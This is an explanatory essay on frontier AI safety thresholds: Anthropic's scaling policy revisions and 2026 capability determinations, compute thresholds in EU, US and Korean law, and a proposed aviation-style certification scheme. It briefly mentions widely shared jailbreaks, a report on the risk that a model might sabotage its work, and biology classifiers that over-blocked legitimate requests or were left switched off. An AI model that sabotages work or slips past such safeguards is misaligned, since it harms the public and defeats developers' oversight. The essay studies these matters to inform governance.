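Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had determined that every earlier model was below the threshold, but it could not determine whether Opus 4 was. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic thought this result was close enough to its level of concern that it could not dismiss the risk.

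Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to adopt. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The company reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published it, but the change needed only the approval of the company's own board. An aircraft maker would need the FAA's agreement to drop a requirement so late.

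OpenAI made its first High classification in biology on 17 July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse websites and run code on a user's behalf. OpenAI, too, said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning line for these weapons.

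Precaution was probably the right policy, since the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But when a model is placed in a tier as a precaution, outsiders such as governments and rival companies cannot tell whether it is well above the tier's threshold or slightly below it.

### Version 3.0 and the end of fixed levels

Anthropic (2026) gave this uncertainty as one of its main reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone could not show that the risk was high. A large trial that Anthropic supported in a working laboratory also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful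 models were available by the time such a study finished.

Anthropic had similar trouble outside biology. In its public log of policy changes, it recorded its decision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating entry-level AI research (Anthropic, 2026). The company wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although the policy required one only for models that had reached the threshold.

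Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite: governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had described its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The central change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was to this commitment. The new version separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less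 safe. It now commits to delay only in certain circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, in which case it must match them before proceeding. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

The policy now relies heavily on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but is not bound to reach. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the models' abilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining danger, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.

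Anthropic still uses the ASL names for safeguards already in place, such as "ASL-3 protections". For future models, it has dropped numbered levels with fixed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid". A developer should instead make a strong argument that, for example, small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Aviation rules contain both kinds of requirement: Part 25 prescribes an exact climb gradient in one place and requires an analysis of failures in another. A requirement for analysis is more adaptable, but somebody has to judge the result. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it would eventually like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

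*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research institute GovAI, welcomed the new reports but noted that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself. On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but it worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, addressed readers who would miss the "hard commitments". It pointed out that the policy had never been as binding as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. That is true, but it also means that many outsiders trusted the earlier versions more than they should have.

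The policy has changed eight times since 2023.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets up the AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards; replaces tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far enough below the line |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
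| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates company plans from industry recommendations; adds Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again; allows more secrecy inside the company |

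Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Some earlier changes followed from the company's failure to meet its own rules. In its first-year review, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety margin. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. The next version allowed six months between rounds instead of three and dropped the numerical margin, on the grounds that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. Each relaxation had a technical justification, but Anthropic was approving changes that it wanted for itself.

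### The decisions of 2026

The redefinition of CB-2 in May 2026 had the most direct effect on a tier decision. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered the required destructiveness to a level comparable to COVID-19 but raised the required capability, so that a model must be able to *replace* rare experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about.

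In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 in CB-1 but not CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That sounds close to the threshold Anthropic had replaced a few weeks earlier, but the old threshold also required a more destructive weapon, so Mythos 5 might not have crossed it. An outside regulator would still have wanted the model judged under both definitions.

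Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence for that decision, noted how much the decision depended on exercises with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. Exercises with people are more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow and hard for an outsider to repeat.

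Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with it, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests. It still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model, and these limited its ability to replace a rare expert. Anthropic therefore chose CB-1 again, but gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced with Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general users.

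Whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, reaches a capability threshold depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. According to the system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), participants had 16 hours to work on one of two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. Sixteen people worked on each problem, and 13 in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare-earth group said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

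The time saved nearly doubled between the two models, which suggests significant help, but the low feasibility scores suggest that the model still cannot do an expert's job. The second finding matters more under the current definition, and Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, agreed with the decision but not with the method. Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement, without saying beforehand what result would change that judgement. Mowshowitz doubted that this would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. That seems the more important criticism, because a threshold is only useful if a company can tell when a model crosses it.

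*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay prompted by the Mythos 5 decision, pointed out that Anthropic had added protections for both kinds of weapon although it judged the model to have crossed only one line. The essay proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has begun to remove. This would fit what Anthropic did better than two distant thresholds do. It would also create more lines to argue over, and each would need a test that can show whether a model has crossed it.

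The threshold for AI research has been even harder to settle. Under version 3.4, it is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. If AI is speeding up research but other factors are slowing it by as much, the threshold is not met. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. Mowshowitz objected strongly to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

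### Equal capability and unequal risk

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A capability evaluation of the underlying model would put both in the same tier, even though a stranger with bad intentions could do far more with unrestricted access to Mythos than with Fable.

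*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. Its example is a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

Suppose that ten people a year try to make a weapon with a certain model, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past its safeguards. On average, one person gets through every ten years. If the developer published the weights without safeguards, all ten would get through every year. The model would be no more capable, but the risk would be a hundred times greater. Risk thresholds are hard to use because nobody knows how many people would try, how many of those the safeguards would stop, or how often the model's help would lead to a working weapon.

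Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using both. In their proposal, a company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for day-to-day decisions. They thought regulators, not companies, should ultimately set the acceptable risk, because the public bears the harm.

Two cases reported in August 2026 showed how a model's risk can change while its capability stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5 by about 85 percent, because the classifiers were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic kept the blocks on dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. A week later, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin,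 2026) described an 11-month lapse in which contractors giving feedback on Anthropic's models exchanged 133 million messages with them while the biological weapons classifiers were off. The lapse was less dangerous than the same number of unfiltered messages from the public would have been, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group, but a tier based on capability would not have revealed it.

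Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the lapse and downgraded a verdict the company had reached in February. Anthropic's policy requires these reports to cover notable departures from the safeguards it has described, so self-reporting worked in this case. The reports also move the policy closer to risk thresholds, since they must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. But Anthropic has not said how much remaining risk is too much, so there is no number to compare the assessments with.

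### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

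Almost none of the companies stated a numerical limit on acceptable risk, named a level of capability at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for dangers they had not thought of. The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since the criteria come from industries with decades of accident records and AI developers have no comparable data. The study also graded written policies rather than conduct, so a company could have earned full marks for its classifiers and still left them switched off for contractors. But developers don't need accident records to set a pause threshold, because they only have to decide when to stop. Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic moved away from such a threshold by making its only firm commitments to delay depend on what its competitors were doing.

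## 2023 to 2026: training compute as the legal line between models

The thresholds in the developers' frameworks would have been hard to write into law, because a court would have had to decide how much help to a novice counts as significant. Legislators wanted a threshold that a company could check for itself before it had a model to test, and in the United States, the European Union and South Korea they chose training compute.

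*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for using training compute as the line. Developers have to estimate compute before training, to budget for runs that cost millions of dollars, and can calculate it afterwards from the model's specifications or from hardware records. The company that supplies the chips can check the result without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to game. A developer might be able to arrange a low score on a particular test, but with a given training method, using less compute means building a weaker model. And because computing is expensive, a high threshold leaves out most universities and small companies.

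### Calculating training compute

For language models, engineers use a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it is trained on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error takes about four more.

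Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 that California and New York use, so the model is in the EU's strictest class but is not a frontier model under either state's law.

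Hardware records give a separate check. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 20,000 chips ten weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed. A developer could not easily hide computing on that scale from its supplier. Spending is a rougher check. Assuming an optimistic rental price, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

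There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler thought this mattered little while the largest training runs were growing fourfold each year, but it matters more to a company whose model is close to a legal threshold.

### The lines in law

| Law | Line, in FLOP | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Ended January 2025 |
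| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 in the draft decree | None in the draft | In force since January 2026 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to use training compute as a legal line. A developer planning or carrying out a training run above the line had to notify the federal government, describe how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the line was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

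Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training has finished. Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the class if the Commission is not persuaded.

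Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

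The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets two levels of duty. Any developer above the compute line must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering, for example, its intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework and comply with it. In its reports, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from these larger developers.

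SB 53 uses compute and revenue to select the companies, and lets them set their own capability tiers. Each large developer's framework must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but to change a threshold it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act therefore allows changes like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

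New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law than it does now. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and brought the law much closer to California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than California's law in a few places. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a repeated violation can carry a $3 million penalty.

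The New York law also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the statement does not have to describe what the company's models can do, and the Act gives the state no grounds for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous.

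South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The draft decree that accompanied it classed systems trained with at least 10^26 operations as "high-performance AI", according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life. The Korean threshold, like the others, is a total number of operations, although the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives it in operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed.

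Accounts of the final decree conflict. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the science ministry would keep the draft largely unchanged and temporarily suspend some fines. On the day the law took effect, Jie (2026) listed safety duties for high-performance AI as one of the law's three subjects in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes a signed decree without the drafted safety provisions. The first two accounts seem more likely to be right, because the Act itself imposes the safety duties and relies on the decree to define which systems they cover.

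None of these laws creates a certificate. A developer that exceeds a compute threshold must notify someone, test something or publish something, but no regulator has to accept the evidence before the model goes on sale. California and New York let a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model. The EU comes closest to certification, since the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but it has to find grounds to intervene. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that its design meets safety standards before the regulator will certify it.

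### How well compute tracks danger

Heim and Koessler describe three links between compute and risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text or other data. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Researchers have fitted equations called scaling laws to the first link, and can use them to forecast how well a model will predict the next token. The other two links are less predictable, so that forecast doesn't establish whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least up to a certain size, and some abilities seem to appear in jumps. Risk also depends on how well society can defend itself.

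Even before the EU's rules for these models took effect, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) said that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the compute line. Efficiency is the simplest of these problems. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed line.

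Distillation can have the same effect much faster. A developer collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model on them, which gives the smaller one some of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. A recital in the EU Act counts compute spent generating synthetic data, which seems to cover the large model's answers. The California and New York laws count the original training run and the developer's later modifications, and do not mention distillation.

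In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this and other improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. If so, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could perform like one trained with between 1.9 × 10^26 and 7.6 × 10^26 operations, which is well above the American line, even though its own compute would be well below that line.

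Heim and Koessler nevertheless wanted regulators to count only the main run. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and outside companies often did it many times. But Heim and Koessler wrote in May 2024, before developers began using much more compute for reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length. The EU recital and both state laws also count the developer's later training, which now looks like the better approach. Including it makes the total harder to estimate in advance, because the rule of thumb covers only the main run.

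None of the lines counts the computation that a finished model uses to answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. A user who pays for ten million tokens may get a much better answer to a hard problem, but the model's legal class stays the same. Legislators could not simply add this computation to the training total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cautions that the amount of computation in answering that makes up for a given amount in training may differ from task to task.

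The lines also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. The paper's median forecasts imply about 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. For models above 10^26, the median forecast is 24 at the end of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 12 to 38, and 81 at the end of 2028. Even counts of existing models rely on outside estimates when developers keep their figures private. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European line, which dates from 2023. The EU meant that line to identify the most advanced models, but it now covers many that are far behind the leaders.

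### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these criticisms and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that compute should determine only which models get a closer look, and that capability evaluations should then determine which safeguards those models need. A cruder measure should trigger requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse.

Other fields also use simple numbers to decide which rules apply. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. The FAA's Part 23 similarly sets requirements by seat count, which a manufacturer knows from the drawings but which is a poor guide to whether the aeroplane is safe.

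This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, because that mistake mainly leads to unnecessary testing and paperwork. It is a weaker answer when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because no later test will correct the error. Boeing made this kind of error when it misclassified MCAS.

California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The revenue test widens the gap. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk, even though its model would be no safer than the same model from a large company. Such start-ups should also become more common,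 because the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years. The revenue test does spare small developers the compliance burden that worried Marcus.

### Moving the line

It is not obvious whether a compute line should be raised or lowered, because there can be reasons for both at once and a single number cannot address them all. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give two reasons to raise it: experience may show that models just above the line are harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, the rules reach companies less able to bear the cost.

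The European Commission has the broadest power to respond. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, which it can do by delegated act, without waiting for a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher line to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower. As of April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the consolidated text of 27 July, less than a week before enforcement began, kept the threshold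 at 10^25.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It must consider criteria including the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it accepts. In guidance on AI agents, it adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a small distilled model, or one that becomes dangerous when it can run programs and browse the internet. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used this power. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. An unofficial report that it designated three models in May 2026 remains unconfirmed.

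The other governments have fewer options. Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to replace the 10^26 threshold, but the order ended before the department did so. South Korea's Act leaves the threshold to a decree, so the government can change it without amending the Act. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can add reporting requirements, and from 2028 it must recommend any updates to the law each year. It has no express power to change the threshold or to apply the law to a smaller model.

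California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that a definition applied to it, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders could verify that it applied. Heim and Koessler count these among the main advantages of using compute. A developer could not tell before training whether a model would cross a capability threshold, and such a threshold would be hard to keep simple or verify from outside. The department is therefore more likely to recommend changing the compute threshold than replacing compute with another measure.

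## 2024: a full certification procedure modelled on the FAA's

A regulator that uses a compute threshold to pick out models for closer review still needs a way to decide which of them to allow. Cole Salvador, a Harvard undergraduate, set out a procedure for this in *Certified Safe*. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy would run it, though another agency would serve equally well. The agency would certify the model itself, not the products other companies build on it. It would also certify the data centres that train and run the model, much as the FAA approves factories.

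The procedure has five phases. Each of the first four ends at a gate, which a project can pass only with the agency's approval.

| Phase | Document at the gate | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Compute report | Entry into the certification process |
| Before training | Training authorization | Training |
| Training | Certification basis, certification plan and final model | Formal testing |
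| Compliance showing and finding | Deployment card and instructions for continued safety | Release on stated conditions |
| Post-deployment | None | Continued use, unless the agency suspends or revokes the certificate |

An imaginary model shows how the gates work. Suppose that a company called Larkfield plans to build a model called Heron.

### From first plans to permission to train

During ideation, Larkfield talks informally with the agency about what Heron might be able to do and how the company could show that those abilities are safe. If Heron will have an untested feature, both sides can start designing tests for it. Larkfield then reports its planned compute. Heron will have 1 trillion parameters and train on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Later training will add 0.6 × 10^26. The total of 3 × 10^26 is three times the threshold, which *Certified Safe*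 borrows from President Biden's executive order.

The agency could also include a model below the compute threshold if its design or expected abilities were unusual. This partly closes the gap left by a threshold based on compute alone, but only if the agency learns of the model, and a company far below the threshold has little reason to contact the agency.

Before training, the agency appoints a certification board made up of its own senior officials and inspectors, independent machine-learning experts and any consultants the board asks for. The board decides how closely to supervise the project, based on Larkfield's experience, the novelty of the design and how soon the company wants to release the model. The board then approves or rejects Larkfield's documents at every later gate.

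Larkfield now applies for a training authorization. Its application describes Heron's architecture and training data, the planned release, and the compute for each stage of training. It also sets out safety measures for the training run and security for every site that will hold the weights. *Certified Safe* suggests grading sites by the strongest attacker they can keep out, from a moderately capable group up to a state. The safety measures must include a buffer so that they still work if the model turns out somewhat more capable than expected.

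The application must also contain checkpoint capability estimates, the most original part of the scheme. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model that testers can examine before training finishes. For each checkpoint, Larkfield predicts Heron's scores and gives a tolerance range around each prediction. The board is unlikely to authorise training unless it can verify the reasoning behind the predictions. The authorisation fixes the model's design, the timetable, the total compute, the approved data centres, and the safety and security measures.

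Salvador expects this to reward accurate forecasting. A company that overestimates its model's capabilities has to pay for unnecessary safeguards, while underestimating them risks a pause in the middle of an expensive training run. But a company in a race might well risk the delay to avoid paying for safeguards now. It could also ask for a wide forecast range, which the scheme allows for particularly novel models. Unless the safeguards have to match the top of the range, a wide range adds no cost and makes an alarm less likely for the models that most need one.

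### A score above the predicted range

In one forecast, Larkfield expects the finished model to score between 52 and 68 on a 100-point test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The company has prepared safeguards and security suitable for a score of up to 75. The best existing model scores 72.

| Share of training complete | Original forecast | Revised forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
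| 25% | 38 (33 to 43) | | 40 |
| 50% | 47 (41 to 53) | | 61 |
| 75% | 54 (47 to 61) | 71 (65 to 77) | 70 |
| 100% | 60 (52 to 68) | 79 (72 to 86) | 78 |

Halfway through training, Heron scores 61, eight points above the top of its forecast range and already higher than Larkfield's central forecast for the finished model. Larkfield must now revise its forecasts for the remaining checkpoints. *Certified Safe* does not require Larkfield to explain the surprise, recognising that nobody may be able to.

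The agency compares the new forecasts with the ones it approved. If they point to a significantly more capable model, Larkfield must strengthen its safety measures and site security. The board also considers whether it would have authorised the run if it had seen the new forecasts at the start, and it can halt training if the answer is probably no. It can also halt training in an extreme case, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and seems likely to improve much more.

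Heron is less extreme, but its new forecast of 79 exceeds what Larkfield prepared for. The board decides it would not have let such a model train in Larkfield's data centre, which could keep out criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. It pauses the run until Larkfield has moved Heron to a more secure site. At the next checkpoint Heron scores 70, within the revised range, which gives the board some reason to think Larkfield understands the model again. A second miss would have been a good reason for a longer pause.

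Real cases would be harder to judge, because a developer would make many forecasts. Suppose that the agency checks 20 tests at each of 10 checkpoints, and that each range has a 95 percent chance of containing the true score. About 10 of the 200 scores will fall outside their ranges by chance, and about half of those will be too high. *Certified Safe* does not say how many misses, or how large a miss, should worry the agency.

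### How well developers can forecast

The evidence on whether developers can make such forecasts is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. Scores improved smoothly on only 18 tasks (39 percent) as the models got better at predicting text. On the others, scores fell, rose before falling, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The last pattern is the most dangerous for a checkpoint system, because the sharp rise can't be predicted from early scores. Small changes to an experiment could also make a predictable task unpredictable. The results come from two existing projects, so the proportion could be quite different for the tests a regulator would choose. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is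 more optimistic, and proposes a formula that predicts benchmark scores directly from the training budget.

A regulator may not need to predict a model's scores exactly if it can estimate a ceiling on them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores on six benchmarks for thousands of models. For each amount of training compute, they estimated a score that 98 percent of models would not exceed, then checked it against later models. On four of the benchmarks, the share of later models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of 98 percent. In mathematics, more later models exceeded the ceiling than the estimate allowed, presumably because training methods had improved. These checks covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so the ceiling is a guess for a frontier model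 that uses more compute than any model before it, as frontier models often do.

An agency could also predict how a Heron checkpoint will behave by finding an older model with the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a pattern in which models with the same perplexity have the same abilities, even ones that are hard to forecast. This method stops working once Heron's perplexity falls below that of every older model. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure perplexity could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better.

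Testers can also underestimate a checkpoint if they test it before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from the main training run did nearly as well as finished ones on tests of knowledge, but much worse on mathematics and on following instructions. *Certified Safe* addresses this by having developers fine-tune each checkpoint before they test it, and by treating all later training as part of the supervised phase. The warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that regulation relies too heavily on the size of the main run therefore applies less to this procedure than to most rules.

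### Writing the requirements

While Heron trains, the agency and Larkfield write the documents for the next gate. The agency leads on the certification basis, the list of requirements that Heron must meet before release. Larkfield leads on the certification plan, which matches each requirement with the experiments that will show compliance. In aviation, this planning is a separate stage before testing. Doing it during training saves months, but Larkfield may spend more than a hundred million dollars before it knows exactly which requirements Heron must meet. By then the agency will be under pressure not to set requirements that Heron cannot meet.

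Most requirements would come from a federal code, with different sets for different kinds of release. A model used only by a company's own staff might face fewer rules about bias than a public chatbot. As in aviation, the agency could add special conditions. For example, if the checkpoints show that Heron can browse the internet on its own, the agency might require it to obey robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that automated visitors should not access.

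*Certified Safe* calls for each requirement to be demonstrable and specific, and for the whole list to be comprehensive. The 1.2 percent climb rule for two-engine airliners shows how demanding the first two criteria are. It is demonstrable because pilots can fly the take-off path and measure the climb, and specific because an aeroplane that manages only 1.1 percent fails.

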